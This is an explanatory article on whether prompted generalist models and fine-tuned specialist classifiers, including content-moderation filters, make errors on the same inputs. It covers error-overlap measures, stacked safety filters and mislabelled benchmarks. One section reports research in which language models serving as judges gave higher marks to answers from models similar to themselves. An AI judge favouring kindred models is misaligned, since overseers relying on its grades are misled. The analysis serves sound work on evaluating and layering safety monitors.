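# Shared and separate failures of general pretrained models and specialist trained models

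## Generalists, specialists and what an equal score leaves open

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless messages. A developer can instruct a large, broadly trained model to do the sorting, or train a narrower model on examples that people have sorted by hand. The two kinds of model often get similar scores on the same test, but similar scores don't show whether they make mistakes on the same inputs. This matters because many safety systems run several classifiers on the same messages in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

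An online platform with a written policy on harmful messages can flag them in at least two ways. The operator can give a large language model the policy and a message and ask for a verdict. Or moderators can label thousands of messages under the policy, and an engineer can train a classifier on the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the announcement of two moderation models, explains how these approaches differ. The trained classifier does not take the policy text as input. Its training has to infer the rule from what the messages labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. When the policy changes, the classifier has to be trained again, while the language model only needs an edited prompt.

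The prompted language model is a *generalist*, a model pretrained on broad data and applied to a task by instruction or label names, without training on that task's labelled examples. The classifier built from the moderators' labels is a *specialist*, a model trained on labelled examples of one task. Either model can let a harmful message through, which is a *miss*, or flag a harmless one, which is a *false alarm*. The same terms apply to other tasks, with "positive" and "negative" items in place of harmful and harmless messages.

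### How the two kinds are built

Pretraining means training on a very large general body of text, usually with an exercise that needs no human labels, such as predicting the next word or a blanked-out one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset, adjusting the model's internal parameters while still using what it learned in pretraining. Zero-shot use skips this second step. The user writes an instruction, such as a request to call a sentence positive, negative or neutral, and uses the model's answer as given. A prompt that also contains a few solved examples is called "few-shot". Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that many off-the-shelf language models have already been fine-tuned to follow instructions or to give answers that people prefer. This general fine-tuning does not make them specialists in subjects such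 as hate speech or film reviews.

Language models for text classification also come in two main architectures. An encoder, such as BERT, processes each word using the words both before and after it. Pretraining teaches it to fill in hidden words. It outputs a list of numbers for each word, and an engineer can train a classification layer on those numbers. A decoder, such as a GPT model, uses only earlier text at each position, and pretraining teaches it to predict what comes next. Decoders produce text, so they can answer an instruction directly. This is why the typical generalist is a large decoder and the traditional specialist is a small fine-tuned encoder.

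Treating decoders as generalists and encoders as specialists is only a habit, though, and developers fine-tune decoders too. It also makes comparisons harder to interpret. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matched encoders and decoders of 17 million to 1 billion parameters on the same data with the same recipe, so that only the pretraining exercise and the direction of attention differed. The encoders did better at classification and the decoders at generating text. An encoder of 400 million parameters beat a decoder of 1 billion on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. So when a prompted GPT model and a fine-tuned BERT make different errors, the labelled training is only one possible explanation, because architecture, size and pretraining data usually differ as well.

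Engineers build most specialists in current use by fine-tuning a pretrained model, called the *base model*, and the resulting systems range from more specialist to more generalist. *Llama Guard (2023)* describes an early method for tuning a large language model into a safety classifier that can adapt to different sets of risk guidelines. ShieldGemma, which Google fine-tuned from its Gemma 2 model, is closer to the generalist end. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes it as taking a written policy definition along with the content and returning a probability that the content violates the policy. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, fine-tuned from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, also take the policy as input. OpenAI trained the internal tool behind them, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. Such systems count as specialists because they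 were trained on the task, but their verdicts can still change with the wording of a prompt. A specialist that shares a base model with a prompted generalist may also fail on some of the same cases.

### Two scores of 90%

Equal scores are common enough that the question matters. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports that zero-shot language models matched or beat a fine-tuned BERT-like model at judging sentiment. The fine-tuned models still outperformed most of the zero-shot models at recognising genres and topics, where the labels follow specific guidelines. In content moderation, the best systems of both kinds detect 93–96% of harmful items on the benchmark assembled for *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026).

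Suppose a generalist and a specialist classify the same 1,000 items and each scores 90%, so each makes 100 errors. They could share anywhere from 0 to 100 of those errors. If they share all 100, both models are right on the other 900 items. If they share none, then for every item, at least one model is right. If the errors were independent, the specialist would also fail on about 10% of the 100 items the generalist gets wrong, so we would expect 10 shared errors. A count well above 10 means that something makes the models fail together, and a count well below 10 means that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

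In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) compare neural networks with people on image recognition and likewise argue that similar accuracy can come from very different strategies. They say that errors on the same pictures are stronger evidence of a common strategy than a similar number of errors, but that even errors on the same inputs do not prove that two systems work alike.

A disagreement between a generalist and a specialist also doesn't prove that the kind of model matters. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named the situation in which competing models for one task give conflicting predictions on individual cases. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), the competing models came from a single fine-tuning pipeline for detecting toxic content, rerun with different random seeds. Two specialists with the same data and design can thus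 disagree on particular posts just because their seeds differ. A fair test of whether generalists and specialists fail differently has to check whether they differ from each other more than two specialists do.

In the second example, two models differ in the type of error they tend to make. Model A misses 15% of harmful messages and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. Model B misses 5% and raises false alarms on 15%. On a balanced test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, each makes 100 errors and scores 90%. Real traffic is seldom balanced, so the table compares this test with 10,000 messages of which 1% are harmful.

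| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test of 1,000: misses | 75 | 25 |
| Balanced test of 1,000: false alarms | 25 | 75 |
| Balanced test of 1,000: accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 messages, 1% harmful: misses | 15 | 5 |
| 10,000 messages, 1% harmful: false alarms | 495 | 1,485 |
| 10,000 messages, 1% harmful: accuracy | 94.9% | 85.1% |

Model B catches 10 more harmful messages than model A, at the price of 990 more false alarms. Which is preferable depends on what each mistake costs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content moderators, writes the expected cost per message as

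$$R = (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\mathrm{Miss},$$

where π is the share of harmful messages, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and λ is the cost of a miss measured in false alarms. On the balanced test the two models cost the same when λ is 1. At 1% harmful content they cost the same when λ is 99, so model B is the better choice only for an operator who would accept more than 99 false alarms to avoid one miss.

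One percent is, if anything, too high. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets representing one day on Twitter in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% were hateful on average across eight languages. At that rate, the break-even value of λ for models A and B rises to about 344. On these data, neither the trained classifiers nor a zero-shot GPT-5.1 had both few misses and few false alarms.

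A generalist and a specialist with nearly the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. In Hu's results on six balanced benchmarks, the generalist Gemma-2-9B flagged more than a quarter of the harmless items and missed about 8% of the harmful ones, while the specialist Llama Guard 3 flagged about 5% of the harmless items and missed about 35% of the harmful ones. Those rates give accuracies of roughly 82% and 80%.

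### Direction, kind and individual input

Two models with equal scores may or may not err in the same direction, on the same kinds of input, or on the same individual inputs. They can match in one of these respects and differ in another.

Direction, meaning whether a model leans toward misses or false alarms, is the easiest difference to observe, and it depends partly on settings. ShieldGemma turns its probability into a verdict at a threshold of 0.5, and an operator can lower that threshold to get fewer misses but more false alarms, without retraining. The direction of a prompted model can also change, sometimes for trivial reasons. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, the direction reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A difference in direction may therefore reflect how someone configured the two models more than what they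 learned in training.

Differences in how models perform on particular kinds of input are harder to remove by tuning. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, with decoder models on categories that social scientists use to code texts. In one dataset, RoBERTa missed 82% of the texts in the category "unclear", while the best decoder missed 52%. In the category "yes", RoBERTa missed 26% and the best decoder missed 54%. The "unclear" category had only 120 texts, so RoBERTa had few examples to train on, which plausibly explains its weakness there.

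Some generalists and specialists also share a weak spot. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four prompted language models on HateCheck, a suite of test sentences for hate speech detection. They used 421 sentence templates, each with versions that differ only in which of seven groups they name. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and non-hateful items) above 95%, but two of them missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Researchers had reported a gap of this kind in specialist models, fine-tuned BERT classifiers, in 2021.

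Two models can be weak on the same category of input without failing on the same individual inputs. If a generalist and a specialist each miss 30 of 100 hateful messages written in coded slang, their scores for that category are identical, but they may share anywhere from none to all 30 of their misses. If their errors were independent within the category, they would be expected to share 9. Finding the actual overlap requires comparing their verdicts message by message.

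Wang and Song counted the test items that all four of their generalists got wrong. They found 26, which is 9.5 times the roughly 2.7 expected if errors were independent within each type of test sentence. Because they calculated the expected number separately for each type, differences in difficulty between types cannot alone explain the excess. In 24 of the 26 items, the models flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, which HateCheck counts as an error because the abuse targets no protected group. The models therefore applied a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark does. The result shows that models that all score well can share far more errors than independence would predict, but the comparison included no specialist, so it is unclear how many of these errors a specialist would also make.

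The three matters constrain each other slightly. In a task with only two categories, two models that are both wrong about an item have given the same wrong answer, so every shared error is either a shared miss or a shared false alarm. Because models A and B lean in opposite directions, they can share at most 25 misses and 25 false alarms on the balanced test, which limits the overlap to 50 errors instead of 100. The actual overlap could be any number up to 50.

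How many errors the models share, up to the cap, determines whether a second layer is worth adding to a safety system. If the platform runs models A and B together and blocks whatever either one flags, a harmful message gets through only if both miss it. Among the 10,000 messages, model A misses 15 and model B misses 5, so anywhere from 0 to 5 get past the pair, and independence predicts fewer than one. If model B's 5 misses are all among model A's 15, adding model A to model B stops no more harmful messages. It can still add false alarms, because the pair wrongly flags at least 1,485 messages, and 1,980 if the models have no false alarms in common. All of these outcomes are consistent with the error rates in the table.

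Misses and false alarms need separate counts because the rule for combining the layers determines which overlap does damage. When either flag is enough to block a message, harmful messages get through only if both layers miss them, and overlap in false alarms reduces the total number of harmless messages blocked. Some systems run the layers in series instead. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. A harmful message that the front classifier misses never reaches the reviewer, so it makes sense that OpenAI tunes the front classifiers for few misses. If the platform blocked only what both model A and model B flagged, between 15 and 20 harmful messages would get through, but false alarms would fall to between 0 and 495.

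## How to measure whether two models fail on the same inputs

Measuring shared errors requires both models' results on every item. In the earlier example, the generalist and the specialist each get 100 items wrong on the same 1,000-item test. If they share 40 of those errors, the items fall into four groups.

| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
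| Generalist wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Researchers have several ways of turning these counts into a single number, and the choice can change the conclusion.

### Error overlap, φ and κ

*Error overlap* is the number of items both models get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. Here it is 40/(40 + 60 + 60) = 0.25. If the errors were independent, the models would share about 10 errors and each would make about 90 alone, for an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05. Geirhos and colleagues use "error overlap" differently, for the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, which is 0.88 in this example.

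*Error correlation*, written φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of zeros and ones, where 1 marks an error. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and p₁₂ is the share of items both get wrong, then

$$\varphi=\frac{p_{12}-p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}=\frac{0.04-0.01}{0.09}=0.33.$$

The top of the fraction is the share of joint errors beyond what independence predicts. Turning the formula round gives the joint error rate as a sum of two parts:

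$$p_{12}=p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the example, both models would fail on 1% of items by coincidence, and the correlation adds another 3%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this split to find out why some pairs of classifiers share fewer errors than others. They asked 15 language models whether statements were true, and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to make the same judgment. With both methods set to answer "true" equally often, two language models both judged 13.3% of the false statements true, compared with 9.1% for two probes. The coincidence part was 9.3% for the language models and 5.4% for the probes, while the correlation part was nearly the same, at 4.0% and 3.7%. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, and their errors were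 no more independent than the language models' errors.

*Error consistency*, written κ, starts from agreement. The two models are both right or both wrong on 88% of the items. Independent models with the same accuracies would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. κ is the excess agreement as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}=\frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.33.$$

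Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two models are equally accurate, κ equals the share of items on which one model would have to copy the other's result if it behaved independently on the rest. If the specialist copied the generalist a third of the time, it would share about 33 of the generalist's 100 errors through copying and about 7 more by coincidence, for a total of 40. This is a way to picture κ and is not evidence that either model actually copied the other.

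φ and κ match here only because the two error rates match. When the rates differ, κ lies closer to zero than φ does.

### What each measure can hide

Error overlap rises with the error rates even when the models fail independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) gives its expected value under independence as p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) for error rates p₁ and p₂. Two independent models that each fail on 40% of items therefore have an expected overlap of 0.25, the same as the overlap of the correlated pair in the example.

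| Error rates | Items both get wrong | Overlap | φ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10%, independent | 1% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 10%, the worked example | 4% | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40% and 40%, independent | 16% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% and 40%, same φ as the example | 24% | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5% and 15%, as many shared as possible | 5% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The last row shows a problem with φ and κ. Two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes, so neither measure can reach 1 when the error rates differ. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the most they can share is p₁₂ = p₁, and putting that into the formula for φ gives

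$$\varphi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

The earlier models A and B miss 15% and 5% of harmful messages, so their φ on those messages can be at most 0.55. At that value, model A catches nothing that model B misses, but a reader might take 0.55 to mean that the two are only moderately alike. Gorbett and colleagues therefore report φ as a fraction of its maximum, as does Yang (2026) in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a study of filters for the actions of AI agents. A fraction of 1 means that the less accurate model corrects none of the other's errors, though the more accurate model may still correct many of the less accurate one's.

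κ also breaks down near perfect scores. Klein and colleagues show that if one model makes no errors at all, κ is 0 whatever the other model does, and if both are perfect it has no value.

Pooling misses with false alarms can hide how many misses two models share. On the balanced test of 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, models A and B each make 100 errors. If they share all 25 of model B's misses but no false alarms, φ is only 0.17 over the whole test. On the harmful messages alone it is 0.55, the highest value possible given how many each model misses, and on the harmless ones it is slightly negative. An operator who saw only the pooled figure could add model A as a second filter after model B and stop no additional harmful messages. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating one correlation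 for items that a model should approve and another for items it should reject. Across 28 language models and four screening tasks, the average correlations for pairs of open-weight models from different families were close, about 0.58 and 0.60, but the two correlations could differ for individual pairs.

Those figures are on a different scale from φ. Li and Hai assume that each verdict comes from applying a cut-off to a hidden continuous score, and they estimate the correlation between the hidden scores. Under that assumption, the hidden scores in the worked example, where φ is 0.33, have a correlation of about 0.61.

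Two models with the same error rate in every category may still fail on different items, as in the earlier example of coded slang. Uneven difficulty between categories also changes how many shared errors to expect by chance. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 items are sarcastic posts, and each model gets 80 of those wrong and 20 of the other 800. If errors are independent within each category, the expected number of shared errors is about 32, compared with 10 if one ignores the categories. Uneven difficulty can therefore raise φ even when the models have nothing in common beyond their error rates in each category.

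Image-recognition networks can favour different wrong answers and still tend to fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared networks trained on human labels with networks pretrained without them. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, one label-trained network increasingly answered "knife" whatever the picture showed, while three networks pretrained without labels drifted toward "clock". On other altered pictures, such as silhouettes and line drawings, κ between the two groups was as high as κ within each group.

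### Agreeing on the wrong answer

With more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Some researchers therefore measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One pair of models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a benchmark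 of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

In a two-label task such as harmful or harmless, agreement when both models err is always 100%, because only one wrong answer exists. It therefore gives no information about a pair of moderation models and is not comparable with the 60% above. Tieman and Markou express the rate at which two models give the same wrong answer, counted over items that at least one gets wrong, as error overlap multiplied by agreement when both err. With two labels the second factor is 1, so the rate equals the error overlap.

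*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extends κ to account for which wrong option each model prefers and how strongly. The extended measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), uses the probability that each model assigns to every option and is calculated in three steps.

The first finds the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products, and then average over all questions:

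$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{o\in O(x)}p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Here D is the set of questions and O(x) is the set of options for question x. The result is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities.

The second finds the agreement to expect from independent models. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models put on the correct option. Independent models would both be right with probability p̄₁p̄₂. They would both be wrong with probability (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂), and if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, they would then match in a share m of those cases. For a question with k options this share is 1/(k − 1), and m is its average over all questions:

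$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+m\,(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2).$$

The last step rescales the excess exactly as κ does:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}}-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. On the first question, where the first option is correct, the first model gives the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second model gives 0.7 and 0.3. On the second question, where the second option is correct, the first model gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives 0.6 and 0.4. The observed agreement is 0.61. Both models put an average of 0.55 on the correct option, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21. κ would be 1, because both models get the first question right and the second one wrong.

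If a model outputs only its answer, CAPA assigns that answer a probability of 1. In a two-label task, CAPA then equals κ, so both are 0.33 in the worked example. If those 1,000 items were four-option questions, CAPA would depend on how often the models chose the same wrong option on the 40 items they both got wrong. It would be 0.27 if they did so on 24 of those items and 0.36 if they did so on all 40. κ would be 0.33 in either case.

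CAPA mixes similarity with confidence because it treats answers as random draws. Two identical copies of a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to the correct option of every two-option question have observed and expected agreement of 0.52, so their CAPA score is zero. CAPA also assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options, but Tieman and Markou found that two different models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as an even spread implies, because most models tend to pick certain wrong options. They instead estimate chance agreement from the answers of the other models in their sample.

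### Capability and favouritism

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better models make more similar mistakes. They took the question-by-question results of 130 language models on two hard benchmarks and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They computed each model's average similarity to the models in its group from other developers, because models from the same developer may be similar for that reason alone. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that question difficulty explains the trend.

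Kim and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with their simpler measure, even after allowing for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures and similar sizes. The models in both studies are now old, but shared wrong answers still exceeded chance on average among the 38 more recent models that Tieman and Markou tested. This held even in the fifth of pairs whose writing was least similar in structure.

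The second experiment tested language models as judges of other models' answers. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this correlation, because good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice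 version, by 51% to 41%.

These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse. The capability trend also comes from comparing language models with one another, so it cannot show whether a specialist would share their errors. A third experiment comes closer to testing this, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. In each pair, a small model was fine-tuned on a task and then labelled examples to train a larger pretrained model. The larger model gained more from this training when the two models' mistakes had been less similar beforehand, which suggests that the small specialists had learned some things that the larger models had not.

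### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so another 1,000 items would give somewhat different counts. In the worked example, κ has a standard error of about 0.047 by the standard large-sample formula, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.43. The interval for error overlap is about 0.18 to 0.32. Chance alone does not plausibly explain the 40 shared errors, because independent models with 100 errors each would usually share between about 5 and 15. But the sample is too small to distinguish a κ of 0.33 from one of 0.40. With only 200 items and the same proportions, the interval for κ would widen to 0.13 to 0.54.

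Geirhos and colleagues point out that the confidence interval Jacob Cohen proposed for κ in 1960 is wrong, though researchers still use it. In this example, its formula would give a standard error of 0.057, about a fifth too large.

Klein and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*, which needs no formula for the interval. A program draws 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 tested, putting each back after drawing it, and recalculates κ from the drawn items. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the κ values form the interval. Each draw has to keep both models' results on an item together.

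They applied this method to a well-known comparison that had ranked 52 image models by their κ with human observers. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them. The ranking among the models was much less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have ranked second on this measure.

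Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items and an accuracy near 75%, and no higher than 90%. The accuracy advice is hard to follow for safety classifiers, which often score above 90%. If two models each make 20 errors on 1,000 items and share 8 of them, κ is 0.39, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.58. The number of errors limits precision more than the number of items does. A benchmark with thousands of harmless messages and a hundred harmful ones can therefore measure shared false alarms well but shared misses badly.

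### A measurement procedure

A comparison of a generalist with a specialist can avoid most of these problems if the evaluator takes the following steps.

1. Run both models on exactly the same items, with labels that follow one policy, and store every verdict along with the prompt and the model version that produced it. Yang requested one version of a language model and later found that the provider had used another for 50 of 112 batches.

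2. Decide what counts as a miss before looking at the results. In Yang's study the models could block an action, allow it, warn about it or send it to a person for review. Counting "review" as a miss instead of a catch reversed five conclusions.

3. Match the thresholds. On a separate set of items, adjust one model until both flag the same share of harmless messages. If the generalist gives only a yes or no, adjust the specialist. Settings can matter a great deal. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, pairs of language models both accepted 30.2% of the false statements at their default thresholds, and 13.3% once the researchers had corrected the models' lean toward "true". An operator should repeat the count at the thresholds the system will actually use, since those determine what gets through.

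4. Make one two-by-two table for the harmful items and another for the harmless ones. The first holds the shared misses and the second the shared false alarms.

5. Publish the four counts from each table, so that others can calculate any measure they prefer. Add φ with its maximum and a bootstrap interval.

6. Measure pairs of the same kind on the same items, such as two specialists trained with different random seeds and two generalists. In Li and Hai's data, repeated runs of a single model had a median hidden correlation of 1.00, so a comparison of one model with itself mostly gives an upper reference point. To test whether the generalist and specialist really share fewer errors than two specialists do, calculate both values of φ in every bootstrap draw and take the interval of their difference. If that interval includes zero, the test has not shown that the kind of model matters.

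## Hard inputs and wrong labels that defeat both kinds of model

Two models with nothing in common can still share far more errors than chance predicts, because the test items may cause the errors. An input may lack the information needed to classify it, the definitions of two categories may overlap, or the reference label (the answer the benchmark counts as correct) may be wrong.

### Missing information and overlapping categories

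A message such as "do it tonight" could be a threat or a reminder to book a table, and only the earlier conversation would show which it is. A model that sees only the message has to guess, and the sensible guess is the more common meaning. Two models that guess this way will both be wrong whenever the rarer meaning is correct.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an extreme case of missing information. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types of document. Some scans show only a notice that the image is not available online, and most of these are labeled "advertisement". Each of the 45 specialists that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, so they got the 11 pages with other labels wrong. They got the other 43 right only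 because the training data contained the same notice with the same label. A generalist has not been trained on these examples, so missing information can also cause errors that only the generalist makes.

When categories overlap, even a clear input can fit two labels, but the benchmark accepts only one. Models that interpret the category names literally tend to pick the same label, and they are all wrong when the annotators chose the other.

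The clearest example comes from intent classification, which means working out what a user wants from a voice assistant or chatbot. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 language models 500 commands from MASSIVE, a dataset with 60 intents. The prompt listed the intent names, and the models had no training on the task. Confusing "play_music" with "music_query" was the most common error for 21 of the 41 models and among the top three for 26. These models came from many developers and varied widely in size, so Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the confusion more than any model's design did.

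They counted confused categories, so the count does not show that the models failed on the same commands. All 41 models were also generalists, whereas a specialist trained on MASSIVE could learn from the labelled examples how its annotators distinguished the two intents. Overlapping names are therefore more likely to make generalists fail together than to make a generalist and a specialist fail together.

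Training helps less when annotators disagree. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined a benchmark of questions about pictures in which ten people answered each question and the most common answer became the official one. Fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer for 19% of all the questions, and for 66% of the questions that all six tested models got wrong.

### Sorting errors by cause

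Researchers have studied such errors most closely on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that sorts a model's errors by likely cause, and applied it to 962 models. For each error, the program tries explanations from least to most serious and stops at the first that fits.

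The program first checks for errors that are faults of the benchmark. For example, a model may have answered "tusker", meaning an animal with tusks, for a photograph labelled "African elephant", or the picture may show an ox, a barn and a fence when the only accepted answer is "ox". The program next checks for confusions between very similar things, such as a cornet and a French horn, and for pictures of something outside the 1,000 categories, for which the model names a close relative. It then checks for untypical examples of a category and for misleading associations, such as the answer "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains with no skis. It counts any remaining errors as unexplained failures.

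Pictures with several objects accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors. After the program set aside errors caused by flaws in the benchmark, confusions between similar categories made up as much as 88% of the remaining errors on living things and 50% on man-made objects. A model's accuracy largely predicted its mix of error types, whatever its architecture or pretraining data. Two equally accurate models are therefore likely to make similar kinds of error, though not necessarily on the same pictures.

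Peychev and colleagues compared the program's explanations with those experts had given for 378 errors of one model. The program failed to explain 62 of the errors, and its explanations matched the experts' for 73.1% of the rest. Because it always chooses the mildest explanation, it may attribute to the benchmark some errors that a model would have made anyway.

### How wrong labels create shared errors

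Suppose that 30 of 1,000 test items have the wrong label, and that a generalist and a specialist both classify those 30 correctly. The benchmark counts all 30 as errors for both models. Suppose each model also makes 70 real errors on the other 970 items, independently of the other. They would share about 5 of those (70 × 70/970). Each model scores 90%, as in the earlier worked example, but 30 of the roughly 35 shared errors come from wrong labels.

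| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 100 | 70 |
| Shared errors | 35 | 5 |
| Error overlap | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| φ | 0.28 | 0.00 |

In the worked example, the two models shared 40 errors and φ was 0.33. About 36 wrong labels would be enough to produce that result even if the models' real errors were independent.

The effect grows as models improve. If each model made only 20 real errors on the 970 items, both would score 95% and φ would rise to 0.59, although their real errors would still be independent. Wrong labels may therefore contribute to the link between accuracy and similarity that Goel and colleagues found among language models.

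If a harmless message in a safety benchmark is mislabeled "harmful" and both models correctly let it through, it counts as a shared miss. If 3% of the 500 messages labeled harmful in the earlier balanced test were actually harmless, 15 of model B's 25 recorded misses could be correct decisions.

A 3% rate of wrong labels is realistic. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had crowd workers review flagged items, with five workers per item. They estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and 5.8% in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. Both figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged items.

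Guo's audit, from November 2026, uses a complete human relabelling of the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures, in which 11.1% of the original labels were judged wrong. Among the 1,892 pictures that all 66 specialist models in the main analysis got wrong, 61% were wrongly labelled. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single labelled object that every model failed to name. So most of these pictures looked impossible because of faults in the benchmark. The figures depend on who does the relabelling. With a second set of human labels, the 61% rose to 69%, and the two sets agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of pictures.

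Guo also found that wrong labels are more common among pictures that more models fail on. A curve fitted to the specialists' results predicted the share of wrong labels for groups of 22 generalists, and was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. The share therefore rises in much the same way for both kinds of model, but the curve does not count the pictures that both kinds miss.

When models are very accurate, even rare label errors can account for most of the remaining errors. In CIFAR-10, a simpler set of pictures, 0.8% of test labels disagree with the most common human answer. In one of the strictest comparisons, no classifier matched the label on 13 pictures, and 7 of those labels were wrong.

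Text benchmarks have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag suspicious items in language model benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81% had wrong labels or were matters of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. Some of the errors came unchanged from older datasets, so one bad label can create shared errors on several benchmarks.

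Wrong labels do not explain every shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated with one another at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme questions counted for less. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect reference answers changed the average error per question by only 5.3%.

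### When wrong labels drive the models apart

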